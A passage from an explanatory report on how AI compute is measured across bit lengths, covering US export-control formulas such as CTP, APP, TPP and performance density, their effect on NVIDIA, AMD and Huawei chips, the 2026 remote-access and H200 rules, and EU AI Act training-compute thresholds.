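| One 910C, in H100s | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Horinger's 910Cs, in H100s | 80,000 | 83,000 |
| Colossus 2, in H100s | 1.11 million | 1.11 million |
| Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 | 7.2% | 7.5% |

Choosing 8-bit or 16-bit performance barely changes the result, because the Huawei and NVIDIA chips all run about twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. Uncertainty about the number and type of chips has a far larger effect. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

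Using 4-bit precision would change the comparison more. Assuming the 910C handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, Horinger's share falls to 3.6% if all the chips at Colossus 2 are B200s, and to 2.4% if they are all B300s.

Sites can also be compared by electric power, which doesn't depend on a number format. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the site's computers, compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Horinger is therefore 18% as large by power, but smaller than that by arithmetic, because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt.

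The choice of format will matter more once American data centres fill up with Rubin chips. One Rubin has the same peak dense throughput as about 5 Ascend 910Cs at 16 bits, 12 at 8 bits, and 23 at 4 bits if the 910C runs 4-bit operations no faster than 8-bit ones. If one country had a million Rubins and another had five million 910Cs, their 16-bit capacity would be almost equal, but the first country would have 2.3 times as much 8-bit capacity.

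### National totals

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares countries in 16-bit operations per second and puts the US share of its dataset at about 75% and China's at 15%. Switching to 8-bit operations would probably have changed those shares very little at the time, for the same reason that it hardly affects Horinger.

National totals in exaFLOPS can mislead much more, because the same machines can support wildly different figures. For example, NVIDIA and a company called Noetra are building a national AI facility in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips. Its peak could be any of these:

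| Basis | ExaFLOPS |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.9 |
| BF16, dense | 110 |
| FP8, dense | 481 |
| FP4, dense | 963 |
| FP4, sparse | 1,375 |

Two governments can report the same total but have very different amounts of hardware if one counts in FP32 and the other in FP8. One exaFLOPS takes about 500 H100s in FP8, 1,000 in BF16 and 15,000 in ordinary FP32. If both countries reported 300 exaFLOPS of H100s, the one counting in FP32 would therefore have about 30 times as many chips.

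The ratio of FP8 to BF16 speed differs between chips, so no fixed multiplier can convert a country's total compute from one precision to the other. The conversion requires knowing which chips the country has.

Comparing countries by power capacity avoids converting between precisions but has other problems. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the US and more than 24 in China, so China has over 40% as much capacity as the US. Those totals cover all data centres, including many without AI chips. They are also hard to measure, and Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

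## How do US export controls weight operations by bit length?

Since 2022, the US export-control formula for AI chips has multiplied speed by bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Officials have to apply the same formula to every chip when deciding which ones need an export licence, whereas an analyst comparing chips can pick whichever number format suits the question. Earlier US formulas, designed for scientific computers, treated short numbers very differently.

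### Composite Theoretical Performance

For more than a decade, the US measured computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The technical note in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) multiplies a processor's rate, R, by a factor that depends on word length, an older term for the number of bits:

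theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The factor is 1 for 64-bit operations, 0.67 for 32-bit, 0.50 for 16-bit and 0.42 for 8-bit. It can't fall below a third, however short the numbers are. An 8-bit operation counted for more than 40% as much as a 64-bit one, though its numbers have only an eighth as many bits.

Exporters had to calculate a processor's score at every word length it supported and use the highest. Suppose a processor could do 1,000 million floating-point operations per second at 64 bits and 8,000 million at 8 bits. It would score 1,000 at 64 bits and about 3,300 at 8 bits, so the exporter would use the 8-bit score. If the weights were proportional to the number of bits, both scores would be 1,000.

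CTP also counted an integer addition as a third of an operation. If a processor did an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle, CTP treated it as two units and multiplied the second unit's performance by 0.75, so a 64-bit multiply-accumulate counted as 1.75 operations instead of 2. For a few specialised logic processors, the weight was the word length divided by 64, the same proportional rule that the US later adopted for AI chips.

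### Adjusted Peak Performance

By the early 2000s, cheap processors had multimedia instructions that handled several short numbers at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, concluded that counting these operations overstated the scientific capability of such computers by up to a factor of two. Counting them also made CTP harder to calculate, with no benefit to national security. Another complaint was that CTP did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which work on long lists of numbers at once and which the US considered far more important for national security.

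Officials had considered simply counting processors, or adding memory and network speeds to the formula. They found that the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. After a review of government needs and benchmark tests in 2004, they settled on 64-bit floating-point arithmetic as the most meaningful measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to the new formula in December 2005, and the US adopted it the next April:

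Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications with numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly adjusts for how efficiently the two kinds ran real programs. A computer needed a licence for many destinations if its APP exceeded 0.75. This threshold replaced a CTP limit of 190,000 MTOPS.

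This removed the inflation from short words but made the measure useless for AI chips. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at 8 bits. NVIDIA's B300 performs only about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the higher weight its APP is about 1.1. The limit had risen to 70 by 2023, so a computer could contain 62 B300s without exceeding it.

APP is still in use for complete computers, alongside the newer limits for individual chips. A computer can exceed both.

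### The limit of 4,800

In October 2022, the US added an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, to its control list. The entry set a new limit of 4,800 on a chip's trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of each operation. It also set a minimum rate for moving data to and from the chip.

The same rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. The two thresholds are equal if operations are weighted by their bit length, but the definition set no threshold for shorter formats. Reaching 200 petaFLOPS would take about 3,000 H100s at their ordinary 32-bit rate. A matching 16-bit threshold of 400 petaFLOPS would have required about 400 H100s.

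Exporters soon found that the chip limit was ambiguous, because the rule didn't define an operation and the industry didn't define it consistently. A chip that performs 150 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second scores 4,800 if each counts as two operations and 2,400 if each counts as one. The wording also mentioned bit-manipulation operations, and one commenter asked whether that covered any data processing, even in a network router. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide to the calculation but decided to rewrite the entry instead.

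### Total Processing Performance

The rule of October 2023 replaced the old product with Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

**MacTOPS** is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. Bit manipulation and other kinds of processing no longer count.

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Datasheet figures normally follow the same convention, so an exporter can usually multiply the listed TOPS or teraFLOPS by the bit length.

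**Bit length** is the length of the longer input to the multiplication, regardless of the accumulator's width. If one input has 16 bits and the other has 4, the bit length is 16, even though the multiplier needs only about a quarter of the circuitry of a full 16-bit one. CTP had the same rule for inputs of different lengths.

The definition doesn't make entirely clear whether TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory but uses only 19 of them, counts as 32 bits or 19. The choice doesn't change the H100's TPP. At 32 bits, TF32 gives the same value as BF16, and at 19 bits it gives a lower value, which is not used because only the highest value counts.

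If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. For example, a matrix unit that performs 280 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,480. General-purpose cores on the same chip that perform 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second add 320, for a total of 4,800. Under the CTP note, exporters had to count only units that could run at the same time, but the TPP note has no such condition.

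In the Bureau's example, a chip can reach 4,800 with either 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits, so the formula treats integer and floating-point arithmetic alike. The table extends the example to other bit lengths and to the rule's two lower limits. All rates are for dense operations, in trillions per second.

| TPP | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
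|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2,400 | 37.5 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 4,800 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |

Dividing a TPP by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations that bit-weighted counting would assign to the chip, in trillions per second.

A scientific processor can therefore need a licence because of its 64-bit speed, even if it is poorly suited to AI. This fits the aims of the controls, which cover both AI and supercomputers used to design weapons.

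### Which rate counts?

Most AI chips have several peak rates, and the formula uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Here is an invented chip:

| Advertised rate | Trillion operations per second | × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, dense | 20 | 1,280 |
| FP32, dense | 40 | 1,280 |
| BF16, dense | 290 | 4,640 |
| INT8, dense | 610 | 4,880 |
| INT8, sparse | 1,220 | 9,760 |

The last row doesn't count, because the technical note requires dense rates for chips that offer both dense and sparse rates. The INT8 rate gives the highest remaining value, so the chip's TPP is 4,880. That is over the limit even if the manufacturer sells it as a 16-bit chip and every customer uses BF16. The manufacturer could get under the limit by redesigning the chip to run INT8 at 599 trillion operations per second, which would lower its TPP to 4,792.

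Chips like the A100 and H100 score the same at 16 and 8 bits, because multiplying by bit length cancels out the extra speed at 8 bits. The rule of using the highest score across bit lengths matters when a chip is unusually fast in one format.

Under the rule, a chip's rate is assumed to be the highest its manufacturer claims in its documents. (The text reads "in annual or brochure", presumably a misprint for "in a manual or brochure", the wording of the CTP and APP notes.) Officials therefore don't need to test chips, and a chip that delivers less than its advertised speed, as AMD's MI300X did in SemiAnalysis' tests, is still rated at the advertised speed.

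Because the controls exclude sparse rates, a chip's advertised speed could reach twice the limit. This loophole is small for training because 2:4 sparsity saves little time there.

### Performance density

The 2023 rule also closed gaps that the single limit had left. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the requirement for a minimum data-transfer rate from 3A090. (Its reply to one comment says that it kept this requirement, but the revised entry doesn't contain it.)

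Without that requirement, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. But a buyer could still get around the limit by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips. To prevent this, the Bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The area used to calculate performance density is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding a cheap die made with an older process.

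The rule has two tiers. The upper one, 3A090.a, covers chips with either

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, is for less powerful chips that a well-resourced developer could still use to train large models. It covers chips with either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
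- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimetres, a density of 5.92. Splitting the design into three equal chips gives each a TPP of 1,600 on 270 square millimetres. Their density is still 5.92, so the density limit puts all three in the upper tier. Splitting it into four gives each chip a TPP of 1,200, which is too low for either tier. Splitting a design can therefore still avoid both tiers, but it requires four chips instead of one and a way to connect them.

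A manufacturer can also lower the density by using a larger die. The table shows the approximate die area needed, in square millimetres.

| TPP | Upper tier | Lower tier | Neither tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | none | none | any size |
| 1,600 | up to 270 | 270 to 500 | over 500 |
| 2,000 | up to 338 | 338 to 625 | over 625 |
| 2,400 | up to 405 | 405 to 1,500 | over 1,500 |
| 4,000 | up to 676 | 676 to 2,500 | over 2,500 |
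| 4,800 | any size | none | none |

At a TPP of 2,400, the die area needed to stay out of both tiers doubles from 750 to 1,500 square millimetres. A larger die costs more and is harder to make without defects, so the density limits make it expensive to stay just below the TPP limits. The density limits can also restrict a chip that hasn't become faster. If a manufacturer moves a design with a TPP of 2,000 to a better process and its die shrinks from 650 to 400 square millimetres, the density rises from 3.1 to 5.0, and the chip enters the lower tier.

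Many graphics cards for games would also exceed the density limits. The 2023 rule therefore exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. It also creates a licence exception for gaming chips above that level and for data-centre chips in the lower tier. Exporters using the exception must notify the Bureau before shipping to China, and the Bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to object.

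### A limit with no bit weight

A neighbouring entry on the control list, 3A991.p, covers much slower chips and counts all operations equally, regardless of bit length. Its limit is 8 TOPS, calculated as 2 × MacTOPS, so 8 trillion 4-bit operations per second count the same as 8 trillion 64-bit ones. The entry also covers chips that move at least 150 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary memory.

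The table compares how much the four measures count an operation at each bit length, relative to a 64-bit one.

| Bits | CTP | APP | TPP | 3A991.p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |

If a chip's speed doubled every time the number of bits halved, from 64 bits down to 4, its TPP would be the same at every bit length. Its CTP would be six times as high at 4 bits as at 64, and its score under 3A991.p would be 16 times as high.

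3A991.p doesn't weight operations by bit length, which matters only for small chips. A rate of 8 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 16 bits gives a TPP of 128, less than 3% of the main limit, so every data-centre AI chip is far above 8 TOPS in any format. But a small processor with 5 TOPS at 16 bits and 10 TOPS at 8 bits exceeds the 8 TOPS limit only because of its 8-bit rate. The notes for 3A991.p also don't specify dense or sparse rates, so the classification is unclear if a manufacturer advertises 8 TOPS with sparsity and 4 without. 3A991 applies only anti-terrorism controls, which affect far fewer destinations than the controls under 3A090.

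### Changes up to November 2026

The US has amended its chip controls several times since 2023, but the TPP formula appears unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security first revised and clarified the October 2023 rules. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. TPP can't measure memory because memory does no multiplication.

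A January 2025 rule deals with chipmakers that can't easily check what a customer's design will do. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by attesting that the chip's TPP and performance density are too low for that tier. A chipmaker that packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries can instead attest that the chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, which doesn't require knowing its number formats.

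The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to export some chips to China, but it didn't amend the part of the regulations that contains the formula.

The latest change extends TPP from single chips to whole data centres. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount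 of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads over a network. Neither the law firm's list of the rule's changes nor the Bureau's summary includes the TPP formula. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced.

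At 16 bits, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 is 750 quadrillion operations per second, or roughly the dense peak of 760 H100s. The threshold limits how much hardware a company can use at once, but not for how long. A company that rented just under the threshold could match the 2.664 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 146 days.

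## How does the export-control formula rate chips with 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit arithmetic?

A chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP) is its dense peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, using whichever format gives the highest result. For several generations, halving the bit length doubled the speed, so the choice of format made no difference. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 in BF16, 624 × 8 = 4,992 in INT8 and 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 in INT4. Newer chips run some formats much faster than this doubling would give, and those formats now determine the score.

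### Scores by format

Each figure in the table is the chip's dense peak in its fastest format at that bit length, multiplied by the bit length. The highest figure in each row is the chip's TPP. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, has peaks of 148 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 296 trillion in FP8.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | none | none |
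| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | none | 4,992 |
| Huawei 910C | 12,500 | 12,000 | none | none |
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none | none |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 20,900 | none | none |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 |

The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, although the two chips are equally fast in BF16 and FP8. NVIDIA's rack specifications list slightly higher rates for both chips, which would give a TPP of 40,000 for the B200 and 60,000 for the B300. Rubin's TPP is more than twice its 16-bit score.

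AMD's MI355X gets its highest TPP score at 6 bits. Its FP6 peak equals its FP4 peak and is twice its FP8 peak, so the 6-bit score is 1.5 times the score at 4 or 8 bits. AMD could cut the chip's TPP by a third just by limiting FP6 to the FP8 rate. The higher 6-bit score doesn't correspond to much extra speed, since SemiAnalysis expects FP6 to run at least 20% slower than FP4 in practice.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 follows the old pattern, in which halving the bit length doubles the speed and leaves the score unchanged. Huawei announced 1 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2 petaFLOPS in FP4, and both give a score of 8,000. That is about half the H100's score and less than that of Huawei's 910C.

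### Cases the formula leaves unclear

Exporters add up the scores of all the processing units on a chip, but it isn't obvious what counts as a unit. For example, the H200 has the H100's arithmetic circuits and faster memory, and its tensor cores score 15,832. Its ordinary cores also perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and counting them would add 2,144, for a total of 17,976.

Two US measures from January 2026 suggest that officials leave out the ordinary cores when they calculate TPP. One is a tariff with a band that apparently targets the H200 and covers only chips with a TPP below 17,500. The other is a licensing rule for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which gives AMD's MI325X as an example. The MI325X has the same peak rates as the MI300X, so its matrix units alone score about 20,900. Adding just 3 trillion 32-bit operations per second from its ordinary cores would put it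 over the limit, and they perform far more than that. Officials may leave these cores out because they treat each block of the chip, including its matrix units and ordinary cores, as one unit and count only its highest score.

The rule is clearer when inputs have different lengths, since the longer input sets the bit length, but it can produce odd results. For example, a chip that only runs models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, at 400 trillion operations per second, would have a TPP of 6,400, well above the 4,800 limit. If the formula used the average of the two lengths, 10 bits, the TPP would be 4,000.

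The definition refers to the inputs of the multiplication, which have 4 bits in NVFP4, so the B300 scores 54,000. Counting the shared scale factors used in block scaling would bring each NVFP4 number to 4.5 bits and the score to 60,750.

Counting TF32 as 32 bits instead of 19 changes a chip's score only if its TF32 rate is more than half its BF16 rate. A chip that performed 200 trillion TF32 operations per second, and had no other fast format, would score 6,400 if TF32 counted as 32 bits and 3,800 if it counted as 19.

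The formula is harder to apply to ternary weights, because a chip designed for them could add, subtract or skip each activation without multiplying. A chip that handled 500 trillion 8-bit activations per second this way would have a TPP of 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000 if each step counted as a multiply-accumulate. On a literal reading, it performs no multiply-accumulates, so its TPP would be zero. Networks with 1-bit weights and activations raise the same problem, because a chip can run them with simple logic on single bits, and the 2023 rule stopped counting bit manipulation. No major data-centre chip depends on such circuits today, so this gap is theoretical for now.

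### How the limits shaped NVIDIA's chips for China

The A100's TPP of 4,992 is 4% above the 4,800 limit that the US set in 2022. At first the limit applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100, and therefore the same TPP. When the 2023 rule dropped the condition about connections, the A800 and H800 needed a licence.

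NVIDIA then cut arithmetic speed instead. The H20 performs 15% as many operations per second as the H100 in both BF16 and FP8. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, where the lower tier of controls becomes much stricter. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP from 1,600 to 2,400. A version 1.4% faster would have needed a die of 1,500 square millimetres to stay out of both tiers.

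The limits also affected a gaming card because of its 4-bit speed. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is a sparse FP4 rate. Halving it to get the dense rate and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 6,700. The Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has the same number of ordinary cores but only 2,375 AI TOPS, for a TPP of 4,750. Gaming cards below 4,800 are exempt, so NVIDIA could meet the limit by slowing the AI arithmetic without reducing graphics performance.

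### Memory bandwidth

TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory. This is a serious omission for inference, because to produce one token, a chip has to read all the active weights from memory but uses each weight for only one multiply-accumulate per request.

The H20 has faster memory than the H100, at 4 trillion bytes per second against 3.35 trillion. Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters in FP8. At each step, the chip has to read 70 billion bytes and do 140 billion operations for every request. The table gives the times in milliseconds, at peak rates.

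| Chip | TPP | Reading the weights | Arithmetic, 1 request | Arithmetic, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 20.9 | 0.07 | 7 |

The slower of the two tasks determines the chip's speed. With one request, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. With 100 requests at once, the chips can reuse each weight 100 times, and the H100 is more than twice as fast. The H20 is faster up to about 44 simultaneous requests. In practice that number could be higher, because this calculation leaves out the extra data that a chip has to read from memory for each user's conversation.

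The US government restricted the H20 without changing the formula. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, needed a licence. Sales stopped, but three months later the government said that NVIDIA could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Would another formula work better?

Regulators could keep TPP and add a separate limit on memory bandwidth. That would have covered the H20 when it was designed, and US officials have since written bandwidth limits into a licensing rule and a tariff. But it would give manufacturers a second cut-off to design around, and the right level depends on how many requests a customer runs at once.

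Another option is to score every chip in the same format. At 8 bits, the B300 and B200 would tie, and the MI355X would lose its bonus for FP6. But any single format would be easy to exploit. If the limit were 300 trillion BF16 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,800, a smaller chip with Rubin's proportions could stay at that limit and still perform about 1,310 trillion FP8 operations per second. That is more than twice the FP8 rate allowed at a TPP of 4,800. Using the highest score prevents this, but it overrates chips like the MI355X.

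Officials could also measure how fast chips run real programs. This would correct the rating of the MI300X, which has a TPP a third higher than the H100's but multiplied matrices more slowly in SemiAnalysis' tests. Results like these depend on software, though, and AMD's was improving during the tests. A software update could therefore mean that a chip that had been legal to export now needs a licence.

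TPP is practical because a designer can calculate it before making the chip, and a customs officer can check it from a brochure. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected several richer measures of computers partly because they would have required more confidential data. The formula's errors are also small compared with the distance between today's best chips and the main limit. Rubin scores 29 times the limit of 4,800, so it would need a licence under any plausible way of counting 4-bit operations. These errors matter more when officials set a limit just above a particular chip's score or add up the scores of many chips, both of which they have done since 2025.

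### Adding up TPP across chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The Bureau reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so controlling who could build them would help control who could train the models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) was to let small buyers each receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters combined, and it applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't get around it by using several suppliers or subsidiaries. Companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries couldn't use the exception.

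Under the licence application rules, copied in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, exporters calculate the total TPP of an export by adding the TPP of each chip. The threshold of 12,000,000 in the November 2026 rule on remote access is also a total. The next table shows how many chips fit within each total, and the peak capacity of the chips that fit within the smaller total.

| Chip | Chips within 26.9 million | Chips within 12 million | BF16 exaFLOPS within 12 million | FP4 exaFLOPS within 12 million |
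|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,699 | 757 | 0.75 | none |
| B200 | 747 | 333 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| B300 | 498 | 222 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Rubin | 192 | 85 | 0.34 | 3.0 |

The three newer chips provide the same capacity at 4 bits, as a formula weighted by bit length should ensure, but not at 16 bits. A customer who trains in BF16 gets a third less computing power from renting B300s than from renting B200s, and less than half as much from Rubins as from B200s. The threshold is therefore strictest for developers who use older formats on newer chips.

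The Bureau is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the rules for combining data centres.

### The H200 rules of January 2026

Until January 2026, the default was to deny applications to export advanced chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named the H200 and MI325X as examples. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, and the B200 is far above it.

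The exporter has to show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product sold for use in the US. Since every unit of a product has the same TPP, this is in effect a limit on the number of chips. A US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips' TPP and memory bandwidth are no higher than the application states. This departs from the usual reliance on manufacturers' brochures, but the laboratory doesn't measure how fast the chips train a model.

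On the same day, a 25% tariff took effect on chips that fall into one of two narrow bands. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's summary, gives the limits:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Apparent target |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

Chips imported for use in the US are mostly exempt from the tariff. White & Case point out that the tariff works together with the testing requirement. The chips are made outside the US, so a manufacturer has to import them for testing before sending them to China, and the import triggers the tariff. This gives the government the 25% share of sales that President Trump had said he wanted.

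This tariff uses TPP and bandwidth more to describe two products than to measure performance. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second is below the tariff's range, so it would escape the tariff. A B200, which is much faster than either, would also escape it.

Few H200s reached China under these rules. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On November 17, NVIDIA's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said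 the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

### What is in force in December 2026

NVIDIA's decision didn't repeal the licensing rule, and other companies can apparently still apply under it, because Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule doesn't include the limit of 21,000. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation published in the Federal Register, also keeps the tariff in place until the government changes or ends it.

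| Measure | TPP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips | 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a high enough performance density | in force |
| Case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau | below 21,000 | apparently in force |
| 25% tariff | two bands between 14,000 and 21,100 | in force |
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | total above 12,000,000 | in force since November 19 |
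| Yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule | total up to 26,900,000 | never enforced |

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November and went back to requiring licences for a narrower group of countries. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that group because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or the other restricted countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

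## How do legal training-compute thresholds treat precision and sparsity?

US export controls weight a chip's operations by bit length, but laws on AI models generally set thresholds based on the unweighted number of training operations. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used both methods. It measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which accounts for bit length, and it also controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting every operation equally.

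Under that rule, a small buyer's yearly allowance was 26,900,000 TPP. Chips like the B200 have the same TPP at 4 and 16 bits. Running at peak, a full allowance of these chips would take about 690 days to perform 10²⁶ operations in BF16 and about 170 days in FP4.

The laws differ more over integer arithmetic and skipped multiplications than over precision, and several don't mention one or the other.

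### The EU's definition

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

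The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". According to the copy in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*, floating-point numbers are typically integers of fixed precision, scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base. In FP4, for example, 1.5 is 3 × 2⁻¹. Every format from FP64 to FP4 fits this description. The definition sets no minimum bit length and does not weight operations by precision.

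The word "assignment" could be read literally to include storing a result in memory. A multiply-accumulate would then count as three operations: a multiplication, an addition and the storing of the new total. In practice, the Commission uses the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts each one as two.

### Does integer arithmetic count?

An INT8 multiplication with an integer running total involves no floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading it falls outside the definition. If a training run takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 90% of them are in INT8, only 2 × 10²⁴ are floating-point operations, a fifth of the EU threshold.

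Training with integer arithmetic may not work as a loophole. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to count "all operations" equally, which seems to include integer ones, although the rest of the sentence mentions only floating-point precision. Block scaling also blurs the distinction between integer and floating-point formats. In the MX version of INT8, a group of integers shares a power-of-two scale. Each number is therefore an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, which is almost exactly how the Act describes a floating-point number.

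The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Training a large model entirely in integers would also be difficult. Optimisers normally keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, and on a Rubin chip INT8 runs at one seventieth of the FP8 rate.

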